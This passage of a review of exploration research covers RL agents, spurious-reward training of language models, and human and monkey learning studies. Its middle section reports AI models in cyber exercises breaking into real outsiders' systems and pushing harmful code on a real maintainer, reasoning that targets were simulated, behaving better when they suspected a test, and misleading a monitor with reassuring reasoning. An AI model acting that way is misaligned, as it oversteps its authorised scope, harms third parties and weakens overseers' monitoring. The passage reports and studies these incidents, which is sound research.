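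Curi and colleagues tested this on a pendulum that the agent had to swing upright. The agent earned no reward until the pendulum was up, and the researchers varied the penalty for using force. With no penalty, all the methods succeeded. With a penalty of 0.1, an agent that planned for the average of its uncertain predictions succeeded only sometimes, and with a penalty of 0.2, only the hallucinating agent succeeded. The others had learned to leave the pendulum hanging, much as plain SAC learned not to drive the car in MountainCar.

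The method also did better on a reaching task with sparse rewards, and with a running cheetah robot even when using force carried no penalty. It gave no advantage on two arm tasks with smooth rewards, reaching and pushing. Ordinary planning was enough there, since the reward changed with every small movement toward or away from the goal.

Posterior sampling did worse than hallucination in these experiments. The agents' uncertainty came from a group of five networks, and the sampling agent followed one network for a whole episode. One network might predict success at the start of a movement and another at the end, so no single network predicted that the whole movement would work. The hallucinating planner could combine the optimistic predictions. The same freedom to assume good luck everywhere made UCRL2 slow on RiverSwim, so which method is better seems to depend on how good the agent's beliefs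 are. Sampling avoids a lot of misplaced optimism when the agent has accurate beliefs over whole worlds, but five networks may give it too few possible worlds to choose from.

Several researchers have tried to improve the hypotheses that an agent samples and acts on. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proposes giving each network in a group its own random function as a substitute for prior beliefs. *Posterior Sampling for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the method of sampling a complete model of the world to large learned models.

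These methods stop an agent from dropping a possibility before testing it, but they don't solve the enlightened room problem. Even the guarantee for posterior sampling holds only if the agent gives the true world some probability from the start.

If a robot's model is arbitrarily distorted, for example by wrongly making the floor slippery, the robot may explore more or less than before, depending on the distortion, and its performance suffers until it is allowed to learn. A robot with an optimistic model loses performance mostly while testing what it is still uncertain about. That only works if the measure of uncertainty is right. If the robot's network is confident where it has no data, the model won't be optimistic there, and if the network stays uncertain about pure noise, the robot will keep going back to it.

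### Disagreement as an invitation and as a warning

An agent can also avoid states it is uncertain about. *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Filos, Vértes and colleagues, 2022) tested both seeking and avoiding uncertainty, using the same signal. Many agents learn a model of the world and, separately, a value function that estimates the future reward from each state. Suppose the value function estimates 5 for a state, while the model predicts that the next move earns 1 and leads to a state worth 6. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. The two estimates can't both be right, so the agent must have something to learn about that state.

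Filos and colleagues compute such estimates from zero to several steps ahead and take their standard deviation. Adding this standard deviation to a plan's value makes the agent seek out situations where the estimates disagree, and subtracting it makes the agent avoid those situations.

They tested the seeking version on a simulated walker that learned from images. To make exploration harder, they set all rewards below a threshold to zero. These are average scores over three runs, out of a maximum of 1,000:

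| Threshold | Dreamer, the basic agent | Planning with the average estimate | Planning that also seeks disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 720 | 860 | 1,000 |
| 0.3 | 570 | 690 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 210 | 330 |

Seeking disagreement helped, but so did planning and averaging. At the highest threshold, they account for 130 of the 250 points gained.

The researchers tested both versions on a five-by-five grid. They removed one corner from the agent's training data, making it the only unfamiliar square. An agent that sought disagreement reached the corner more often than one that moved at random. When the researchers raised the grid's randomness from 0.1 to 0.5, an agent that avoided disagreement still tended to keep out of the corner. They call this robustness to a change in the dynamics, but it is a limited kind of robustness because the test measured only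 whether the agent avoided the corner.

Still, the experiment shows that uncertainty alone doesn't determine what the agent should do. Unfamiliar areas are worth exploring during training, when mistakes do little harm, but are best avoided when the agent has to perform a task. Low disagreement doesn't prove that an area is safe either, since disagreement is also low when the model and the value function share a mistake. In a set of video games, disagreement was, as hoped, higher on levels the agent had never seen, and it fell when the agent had trained on more levels.

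### Surprise that loosens beliefs

Optimism and sampling, as described so far, assume that the world stays the same. If the world changes after an agent has made 1,000 observations, the agent will be confident in a model that is now wrong. In *Locus Coeruleus tracking of prediction errors optimises cognitive flexibility*, Sales, Friston and colleagues (2019) built an active inference agent that forgets faster when it is surprised. They intended it as a model of the locus coeruleus, a small area in the brainstem that supplies most of the brain's noradrenaline.

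The agent learns by counting how often each action leads to each outcome. After every trial it updates each count $d$ by

$$d \leftarrow d + \text{what just happened} - \frac{d-1}{\alpha}$$

The smaller $\alpha$ is, the faster the agent forgets. The agent measures surprise by how far its beliefs about past, present and future states shift after an observation. $\alpha$ is close to its upper limit when surprise is low, and drops towards 2 when surprise rises past a threshold.

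The effect is large. In a simplified version with two outcomes, an agent with $\alpha = 32$ has long visited a maze arm where it finds a reward 90 percent of the time. It estimates the chance of a reward there at 88 percent. After three visits without a reward, the estimate falls to 80 percent if $\alpha$ stays at 32, but to 59 percent if the failures reduce $\alpha$ to 2. At 59 percent, the other arms start to look worth trying.

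Sales and colleagues simulated a maze with three arms, one of which held a reward 90 percent of the time and the others 10 percent. From time to time they moved the good arm. An agent with $\alpha$ fixed at 2 forgot quickly and often left an arm after a single failure, while an agent with $\alpha$ fixed at 32 forgot slowly and kept going back to the old arm through many failures. The agent with $\alpha$ at 2 collected more rewards when the good arm moved every 15 trials, and the agent with $\alpha$ at 32 collected more when it moved every 50. The agent with the flexible $\alpha$ did at least as well as the better of the two in both cases, and beat both when the arm moved at random intervals. After each move, its errors mounted and its choices became more varied until it found the reward again.

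The comparison slightly favours the flexible agent because it was tested only against the two extremes, and a fixed value in between might have done nearly as well. The researchers also set the agent's surprise threshold using 100 trials of the same task, so the threshold was well adjusted from the start. When a surprise is just bad luck, as it is on one trial in ten in the good arm, the agent discards correct knowledge.

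This is the closest of these methods to Constant and colleagues' method, since both weaken an active inference agent's beliefs about where its actions lead. But Sales's agent weakens those beliefs only when its predictions begin to fail, and it can learn new ones to replace them. Weakening them makes the old habit less attractive but doesn't direct the agent to any particular arm, so it finds the new one by trial and error.

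### How much reward-seeking a map can take

All these corrections depend on the agent going where the evidence is. Shilova, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations*, measured how a learned model changes when the agent spends less of its time exploring. Their agent moved through a branching maze of 127 places, one of which held a reward, while a neural network learned to predict where each move would lead and whether it would bring a reward. At each exploratory step, the agent switched to pursuing the reward with probability $p$. It then followed its own map until it reached the reward, and had to explore for seven steps before it could switch again.

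The network's predictions about the maze got worse as $p$ rose, so its map was most accurate when the agent never pursued the reward. However, such an agent was slow to return to the reward. The agents that reached it fastest had a $p$ of about 0.025 to 0.05, which means they typically explored for another 20 to 40 steps before each pursuit. Agents with a higher $p$ were slower and often failed to learn where the reward was, because they followed maps that they hadn't explored enough to correct.

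The exact range probably depends on the design. An agent in pursuit couldn't stop until it found the reward, even if its map was bad, so frequent pursuit must have done more harm than it would to an agent that could give up. When Shilova and colleagues trained the same network on the recorded paths of real mice, the paths of mice that had spread their visits more evenly also produced better organised maps. Nobody had controlled how those mice explored, so this is only a correlation. The cause is clear in the simulated agents, where the researchers did set $p$, because an agent that is quick to act on its map has fewer chances to find out where the map is wrong.

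## Language models under false rewards, changed rules and false beliefs

A language model has learned a great deal from text before anyone changes its rewards. Changing them can therefore bring out an ability the model already had, which is easy to mistake for learning.

### Random rewards that raised maths scores

Developers often improve a model's mathematics through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks which are correct, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced the check with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Shao and colleagues report these gains:

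| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 |
| Agreeing with the majority of the model's own answers | 27.1 |
| A correct answer, with only one training problem | 26.0 |
| Matching an incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in the required format | 13.8 |

With Qwen, random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards, and rewarding wrong answers worked better than random rewards. The same spurious rewards often produced no gain with Llama3 from Meta and OLMo2 from the Allen Institute for AI.

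Shao and colleagues attribute part of Qwen's gain to its habit of working through problems by writing computer code, which it can't run. Qwen did this in 65 percent of its answers before training and in more than 90 percent after training on spurious rewards. It tends to be more accurate when it writes code, so doing so more often raises its score.

Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits because of a clipping rule in GRPO, the training method. The rule limits how far training can move the probability of each word before the model writes new answers, which in their view favours words that were likely to begin with. Without clipping, the effects of random rewards should cancel, because GRPO compares the reward for each answer with the average for its group, and a random reward is as likely to be above that average as below it.

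If the limit is 20 percent in either direction, then once a word's probability has changed by more than that, only updates that move it back still have an effect. A word that starts with a probability of 0.02 can reach either limit, but one that starts at 0.9 can't reach the upper limit, which would be 1.08. It can only reach the lower limit, and past that only updates that raise its probability have an effect.

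Random rewards therefore made Qwen's behaviour less varied. As the share of answers using code rose from 65 to 90 percent, the entropy of whether an answer uses code fell from 0.93 to 0.47 bits. In MountainCar, by contrast, the simulated car covered more of its valley when researchers added noise to its rewards.

*Reasoning or Memorization? (2025)* argues instead that Qwen had seen the MATH-500 problems before and that random rewards made it recall the answers. On RandomCalculation, a set of newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised, only accurate rewards produced steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers of the network that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recall. However, it treats every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, and a model can also start getting a question right by learning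 to finish its answer properly.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the contamination account. It argues that its training problems don't appear in the published list of sources for Qwen2.5-Math, but this argument is weak because the main worry is about the test problems. A better argument is that random rewards made the basic Llama model worse but improved a Llama model that had already learned from a stronger model's solutions, an improvement that Qwen's memory of a test can't explain. The study also finds that clipping mainly regulates how varied the answers are and provides no useful signal about them.

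Models trained without correct answers can also improve without clipping. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), researchers rewarded a model for the format and length of its answers and still saw large gains with clipping switched off completely. They also tested the method on problems released in 2025 to reduce the risk of contamination. But format and length carry some information about an answer's quality, so this result doesn't show what random rewards would do without clipping.

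Some of the gain may come from low starting scores. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found that several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, reported starting scores that differed from official or standardised results for the same models. They argue that a model trained this way should at least beat the original model given a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no further training.

The broad idea that has held up best is that spurious rewards strengthen something a model can already do. It fits both Qwen's improvement and the basic Llama model's decline, because strengthening a habit helps only if the habit is good. Memorised problems probably account for part of Qwen's gain on MATH-500. In the 2026 version of their summary, Shao and colleagues themselves describe gains from random rewards that don't reflect a real improvement in ability. None of this work suggests that random rewards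 led a model to discover a method it lacked.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to find out the rules and the goal by acting. Earlier in 2026, two leading models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, scored 0.43 percent and 0.18 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, has almost completely solved the benchmark.

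The model's score depends on what it can carry from one move to the next. In one set-up, it keeps only the notes it writes. In the other, it also keeps its hidden reasoning and condenses long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
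| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The model did well at every level of effort when its reasoning was kept, but much worse when it had only its notes, even at maximum effort. Learning a rule is of little use to an agent that loses track of it. The agents in *Cultivating creativity* had a similar problem, because they forgot each square as soon as they left it.

ARC Prize also tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions among those who completed each level. Astra, at maximum effort and with its reasoning kept, needed fewer actions on 96 percent of levels, and on average it needed about half as many. An agent that pressed buttons at random would need far more actions than a person, so Astra's exploration must have been well directed. The count leaves out planning, though, and a model can try many moves in its reasoning before it makes one.

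Another set-up let Astra run its own code. Astra wrote a route-finder for a maze-like game, then added programs for combat and for moving patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened. This is close to what an exploration bubble is supposed to produce, except that Astra could revise its model as it went.

The rules of these games are unknown at first but deterministic, so the scores don't show how quickly a model notices that a rule it relied on has stopped working. The scores of the language model that Rentschler and Roberts trained in changing worlds don't show this either.

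### When the task becomes impossible

Accidents provide some evidence about how models react to a change partway through a task. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to break into a practice computer network and find a hidden piece of data. During 2026, several models doing these exercises got into real systems whose owners had no part in them. Anthropic examined four of these incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September. In each one, the prompt said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

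In two of the incidents, the target disappeared. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off the machine it was supposed to attack, recognised that it could no longer finish, and tried to give up, but the command for doing so didn't work. The model tried to give up seven more times, but in between it kept looking for other routes and eventually got into an outsider's system.

In the other, the test automatically shut down the target after 24 hours. An internal research model noticed, searched for the machine and reached the public internet. It then ran experiments to test whether the internet was real, and wrongly concluded that it was inside a complete replica. It mistook some neighbouring machines for targets in other contestants' exercises and broke into one, but stopped when it recognised a real company's name.

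This was directed exploration, but the model misread what it found. When Anthropic showed the same pieces of evidence one at a time to a separate copy of the model, the copy judged 66 percent of them to be signs of the real internet. During the task, the model had judged only 31 percent that way. The model reached the same wrong conclusion in 75 percent of replays.

Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if a fault had made the task impossible. In every replay that started when the target disappeared, the model ended the task within four turns. When the replay started later, while the model was already deliberating about the internet, it ended the task within ten turns in only 40 percent of replays.

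Anthropic then built simulated tests in which a model could finish only by going outside its limits. One was a capture-the-flag exercise with no permitted solution. The others were coding tasks that required the model to get past the boundary of its simulated workspace.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action, capture-the-flag | Runs with an attempt to cross the boundary, coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
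| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The models rank differently on the two tests. Mythos 5.1 never tried to cross the boundary, but it did something severely harmful in a third of the other exercises. Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave its workspace at a higher rate than Mythos 5, although Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to do so. Another model ran these tests and tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

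Training models to stop when they are stuck may help. Anthropic now trains models in environments where, for example, the task is impossible and only accepting failure earns a reward. It had left early versions of these environments out of the final training of Mythos 5. In an experiment starting from a midpoint in that model's training, adding more of them lowered its average score for biased reasoning from 5.2 to 2.8 on a ten-point scale. The released model scored 4.1. Getting stuck was therefore not enough to teach the model to stop without rewards for stopping.

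### Telling a model that its surroundings are real

The most serious of the four incidents involved Mythos 5, a model Anthropic restricts access to. It published harmful software on a real public site while repeatedly writing in its reasoning that the internet was simulated. In July, Anthropic concluded that its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. In September, it withdrew that conclusion because the evidence for that belief was mostly the models' own statements.

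When separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown each response it had received on its own, they judged 79 percent to be signs of real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in about 1 percent of cases. It was able to recognise them but rarely did so in the middle of the task.

Anthropic also edited the transcripts and let the models continue from there. The edits included signs that the environment was real, explicit statements that it was real, and signs that the model did not have permission.

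| Model | What the researchers added | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Technical signs of a real system | It wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%, but went ahead about as often as before (45%) |
| Mythos 5 | A flat statement that the system was on the public internet | It never used the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated one |
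| Research model | A statement, written into its own reasoning, that the situation was real | It stopped in every replay, up from 5.5% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business | It went on engaging with the target in 67% of replays, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the system forbidding access | This fell to 23%, mostly reading without changing anything |
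| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | This fell to 0% |

To change a model's behaviour, a perturbation has to change a belief on which the model's choice depends. Opus 4.7 had mistaken a real company for its fictional target because their names were nearly identical. It already recognised that the company was real, but it assumed that the organisers had arranged permission. More evidence that the company was real did not change its behaviour, while evidence against permission changed it a great deal.

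The timing also mattered when Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped in 90 percent of replays when the reminder was the last thing in its context, in 55 percent after one more turn of its own activity, and in 40 percent after three turns.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar incident in July 2026. Internet access was deliberate this time, and Mythos 5 went beyond the intended limits in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it tried to get harmful code into a real software project and pressured the project's maintainer. AISI (2026) writes in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that no real-world harm resulted.

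*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the full technical report by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), contains the most direct test of an induced belief. During a long task, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was real. They then either let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the responses, or asked it about its situation.

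After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it just carried on with the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

A rate of 100 percent can hide a change in how readily a model attacks. If a model has a 20 percent chance of attacking at each turn, and an edit halves that to 10 percent, it will still attack within 50 turns in more than 99 percent of runs. The additions may have made Mythos 5 less likely to attack at each turn, even though it still attacked in every run.

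The order not to attack was in the same summary as the facts, and it stopped 22 of the 25 runs, so Mythos 5 wasn't ignoring the summary. As with Opus 4.7, a statement about what the model was allowed to do had more effect than information about what was real. Anthropic's flat statement is an exception, perhaps because it came in the most recent response and concerned the exact system the model was about to use. Nobody tested that statement at different distances from the decision.

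OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 also often attacked in the replays, despite answering that this would harm real people. Only Opus 5.5 never attacked. But the size of the gap between answers and actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in a form of motivated reasoning, probably driven by a tendency to complete its task. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid justification, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas random mistakes would sometimes have favoured the opposite conclusion.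 Mythos 5 used these justifications more than any other model tested.

To measure how common the behaviour was, the researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Opus 4.8 in 8 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent. The other four did so in 1 percent or less. Two of those four were Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which had done something severely harmful in about a third of Anthropic's exercises. Anthropic counted a wider range of actions, but the difference also shows how much these rates depend on the test.

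The newer Claude models may have behaved better because they recognised the test. In their reasoning, they often suspected that someone was testing their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend), while Mythos 5 did so in only 2 percent of runs. A true belief about their surroundings may therefore have improved their behaviour, but only while they thought someone was checking.

### What a replay can establish

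Because an incident happens only once, nobody knows what the model would have done if its prompt had been accurate. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's warning that its first three incidents were isolated and were not a controlled comparison. They involved different models, targets and mistakes, so their different outcomes could have many causes.

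A replay provides better evidence, because researchers can change one passage, keep the rest and run the model many times. If behaviour changes, the edit caused it. Researchers can also replay the same transcript with different models. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of replays from one point in the AISI transcript, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

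These results apply only from the point where the replay begins. By then, the transcript contains many earlier steps towards the attack, and a model may continue them. A replay can't show what Mythos 5 would have done if it had known from the start that the internet was real. Järviniemi and colleagues' 100 exercises reduce this problem but don't remove it, because each begins with a summary of failed attempts.

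For safety, the replays also used simulated responses. The added statement that the maintainer was real was therefore true of the incident but false of the replay, and a model that recognized the simulation would have had good reason to disregard it. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay results for this reason. In the 100 exercises, Astra correctly stated in 89 percent of runs that the responses it received were fabricated. This explanation fits Mythos 5 less well, because it attacked even after answering that a real person would be harmed.

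Even that answer is only indirect evidence of what Mythos 5 treated as true. Anthropic found that the model acknowledged possible harm in 27 percent of answers when the question described the answer as a private note, and in 13 percent otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56 percent of cases and stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7 percent. Anthropic also found signs of unspoken doubt inside the network, but considers them weak evidence because its tools can produce made-up explanations.

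Constant and colleagues could change an agent's model by writing new numbers into a table, and the agent then used those numbers in every decision. Adding a sentence to a language model's prompt may not affect its decisions. The model may reject the sentence, or it may accept it when answering a question but not use it when choosing an action. The AISI replays show that the added information didn't stop the attacks, but they can't show which of these happened.

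Mythos 5's written reasoning did strongly affect another model. Anthropic gave the transcript of its own incident to a monitor, a language model that looks for dangerous behaviour, and the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions. When the researchers removed the reasoning, with its repeated assurances that everything was simulated, it flagged about 50 percent.

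## Experiments and natural experiments on people and animals

Researchers can replay a language model from a saved transcript, but they can't replay a person. So when they change someone's world, they have to compare that person's behaviour with other people's, or with the same person's behaviour before the change.

### Two swapped pictures

In *Novelty is not surprise*, Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021) built a maze out of pictures. Each picture appeared on a screen above four grey disks, and clicking a disk led to the next picture. Twelve people had to find a goal picture ten times, with no indication of whether they were getting closer. Seven of the other pictures formed a path to the goal. At each of these, one disk led forward, one did nothing, and two led to a group of three "trap" pictures, whose only exit led back to the start of the path.

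People needed 118 clicks on average for their first search and fewer than 20 once they had learned the way, whereas clicking at random would have taken about 10,000. After the fifth success, the researchers swapped two pictures on the path without telling them, which changed where some clicks led. The next search took 68 clicks on average. People kept making the right choices at the pictures that hadn't moved and quickly found new ones at those that had.

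Xu and colleagues then compared 13 algorithms by how well they explained the clicks. The best one, SurNoR, uses novelty and surprise for different purposes. If a person has seen a picture $C$ times in $t$ steps, its novelty is

$$-\ln\frac{C+1}{t+11}$$

where 11 is the number of pictures. After 100 clicks, a trap picture seen 30 times has a novelty of 1.3, and one never seen has 4.7. SurNoR treats novelty as a reward, so it heads for rare pictures even when they are several clicks away.

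Surprise speeds up SurNoR's learning. In the version fitted to people's choices, an estimate moved 6 percent of the way towards each new result when nothing surprising happened, and more than eight times as far after a big surprise. If a disk's value drops from 1 to 0, the estimate takes about 11 tries to fall by half at the slow rate, while one try at the fast rate lowers it by nearly half.

SurNoR predicted 51 percent of the clicks in the first search, compared with 46 percent for the best algorithm that sought uncertainty and 25 percent for guessing. In the search after the swap, it did significantly better than a version with a fixed learning rate. Only twelve people took part, but the researchers showed with simulated data that this was enough to tell the leading algorithms apart.

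However, the maze favoured novelty seekers, because their attraction to rare pictures also drew them towards the goal. People kept falling into the traps, so the pictures there soon became familiar, while the pictures near the goal stayed rare.

### When novelty leads nowhere

To separate the two, *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) added a side area of 50 pictures. One disk there always led back to the path, and the other two led to another of the 50 at random. People had to reach a goal five times, and it could be any of three, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. In practice everyone reached the same goal every time, because the chance of reaching either of the others was about one in 100 million. The researchers randomly chose what that goal was worth to each person, so after the first round some people had found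 the best prize, while others knew there were better ones.

The analysis covered 57 people. Those whose goal paid 2 francs searched the longest, and their searches got no shorter over the next four rounds. Some of those who had already found the 4-franc goal also kept visiting the random pictures, although they had nothing to gain. Being lost doesn't fully explain this behaviour, because when the researchers asked everyone to draw the maze afterwards, 30 of the 57 correctly drew the whole path from the traps to the last picture before the goal.

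A novelty-seeking algorithm explained these choices better than algorithms that sought information gain or surprise. Each of the 50 random pictures stays fairly rare however long a person clicks, so the novelty lasts, while the information gain runs out. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare the behaviour to endless scrolling on social media.

The 2-franc group's persistence is weak evidence of a taste for novelty, because these people had good reason to believe that better prizes existed, and the random area was an obvious place to look. The 4-franc group provides better evidence, but it also explored the least. The algorithm has about 30 fitted parameters, and the researchers regard it more as a summary of the data than as a theory of how people think.

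### Changed rewards and changed routes

A well-chosen change can reveal what people have stored about a route they learned. *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments in which people adjusted better to changes in the rewards than to changes in the routes to them.

The successor representation is a way of storing a route that would produce this pattern. For each state $s$, the agent remembers how much it expects to visit every other state $s'$ later on, written $M(s, s')$, with distant visits counting for less. It separately remembers the reward $R(s')$ in each state. The value of a state is then

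$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s, s')\,R(s')$$

Suppose someone knows a house where the left door leads along a corridor to a kitchen with 10 coins, and the right door along another corridor to a study with 1 coin. They then learn, without going through the doors again, that the study now has 20 coins. Their stored predictions still correctly link the right door to the study, so they switch to the right door.

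Now suppose the coins stay as they were, but the person is put down inside the corridors and finds that their destinations have been swapped. The prediction stored for the left door is still "kitchen", because the person hasn't gone through that door since the swap. Back at the doors, the person goes left and gets 1 coin.

| What the person has stored | Choice when the study has 20 coins | Choice when the corridors have swapped |
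|---|---|---|
| Only how good each door has been | left (wrong) | left (wrong) |
| Where each door ends up, and what each room holds | right | left (wrong) |
| Every step of each route, and what each room holds | right | right |

Participants in Momennejad and colleagues' study behaved most like the middle row of the table. Such people respond most slowly to changes in the transition dynamics, which, by the simulation lemma, can also do the most damage to an old policy.

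Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026), in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, repeated the test online with more kinds of change. In one version, people learned which of four paths through a virtual apartment led to the most hidden cash. They then started several times from partway along the paths, where they encountered the change. Finally, they chose again from the beginning, without finding out whether they were right.

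The clearest results come from 130 people with low-risk drinking habits. They adapted well when the rewards changed. When the routes changed, they switched paths no more often than in a control condition where they had no reason to switch.

People also adapted just as well when the new reward lay on a path they had hardly ever taken, which doesn't fit the simplest version of the theory. In that version, the predictions in $M$ depend on a person's habits. Someone who never goes to the study expects almost no visits there, so new coins in it should barely affect their choice of door. Musial and colleagues suggest that people had stored where the paths would lead if they wandered at random, perhaps because the first four rounds had made them try each path once. People may instead have planned step by step but learned about routes more slowly than about rewards, though this explanation fitted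 their choices somewhat less well. The researchers turned to both explanations only after seeing the results.

The people in Xu's maze recovered from a changed route within a single search, but they walked it from wherever they were and saw where it led. Musial's participants had to connect a change they met late in the route with a choice at its beginning, without trying it. This difference may explain why the two results seem to conflict. Changing the world partway along a familiar route may therefore leave a person's first step unchanged until they have gone through the change from the start.

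### People who expect the world to shift

People may also explore because they think the world is changing when it isn't. In *Revisiting the Role of Uncertainty-Driven Exploration in a (Perceived) Non-Stationary World*, Guo and Yu (2021) reanalysed the choices of 21 people who had each played 128 short games with three options. The experimenters had truthfully told the players that each option's average payoff stayed the same throughout a game. In half the games, players first had to take one option four times and another twice, leaving the third untried. They then got between one and six free choices. On the first free choice, most players tried the unknown option about two thirds of the time.

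The usual explanation is an uncertainty bonus like the one in UCB, here a multiple of how unsure the player is about an option. Guo and Yu still found a bonus, and a much larger one, when they modelled players as expecting the payoffs to drift. This model with a bonus explained the choices better than a model with fixed payoffs or a standard reinforcement learning model. The bonus averaged about four times the player's uncertainty. For an untried option, with an uncertainty of 18 points, that comes to 73 points in a game where payoffs ran from 1 to 100.

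Part of the bonus's large size seems to offset a downward drift in the fitted model, where the expected payoff of an ignored option moves towards −82 on average, far below the game's lowest possible payoff. With the average fitted values, an untried option that starts at 40 points has fallen to about 2 by the first free choice, and the bonus then raises it to about 75. If expected payoffs did not drift so low, a much smaller bonus would explain the same choice. The evidence that there is a bonus at all is stronger, because adding one improved all three models.

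The drift may not reflect a belief about the world either. A player who gradually forgot what the options paid could make similar choices. To tell forgetting from an expectation of change, an experimenter would have to vary how changeable the games seemed, which nobody did here.

### Monkeys that explore when they needn't

In *Tonic exploration governs both flexibility and lapses* (Ebitz, Sleezer and colleagues, 2019), two macaques chose among three coloured shapes, and one feature, such as being blue or a triangle, earned a reward. The rewarded feature changed without warning after 15 correct choices, and this happened many times in a single session.

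A statistical model labelled each choice as either following a rule or searching for one. In 85 of the 89 baseline sessions, the first trial after a rule change was more likely than chance to be labelled as searching. This is a little odd, since a monkey can't know the rule has changed until it misses a reward. If that trial is the first choice under the new rule, its label must partly reflect later choices.

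The monkeys also made occasional mistakes, or lapses, when the rule was stable and they knew it well. In sessions with more lapses just before the rule changed, they made fewer errors from sticking to the old rule just afterwards. The correlation was −0.52. It was −0.45 in the monkey with 62 sessions and −0.26, which was not statistically significant, in the monkey with 27. Ebitz and colleagues conclude that monkeys explore at a steady background ("tonic") rate, even when exploring has no immediate use. By contrast, the simulated agent that Sales and colleagues built loosened its beliefs only when it was surprised.

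Noise could produce the same correlation, because a monkey that sometimes chose at random would make mistakes under a stable rule and would also be less likely to repeat an old choice after the rule changed. The pattern of the lapses is better evidence of exploration. Lapses were 1.7 times as likely as chance to change only the colour or only the shape, which helps show whether colour or shape had earned the last reward. The monkeys were also less likely to repeat a choice made in a lapse than one made in another kind of error, though only by about 2 percentage points.

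The researchers then changed the learner instead of the task by letting the monkeys give themselves cocaine in afternoon sessions over six to seven weeks. They tested the monkeys in the mornings, when the drug had worn off. The share of choices labelled as searching fell by 9 percentage points in one monkey and 5 in the other. Both monkeys became more likely to stick to outdated rules. In one, the chance of staying with a rule after an unrewarded choice rose from 2 to 19 percent.

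Their overall accuracy nevertheless rose by 3.6 percentage points, because they also lapsed less. Each rule lasted at least 15 correct choices, so a monkey had many more chances to abandon a good rule than to stick with a bad one. If the rules had changed every few trials, the same loss of exploration would probably have lowered the score. The study had two monkeys and no untreated comparison group, so practice is an obvious alternative explanation, but the effects remained when the researchers adjusted for it.

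### The London Underground strike

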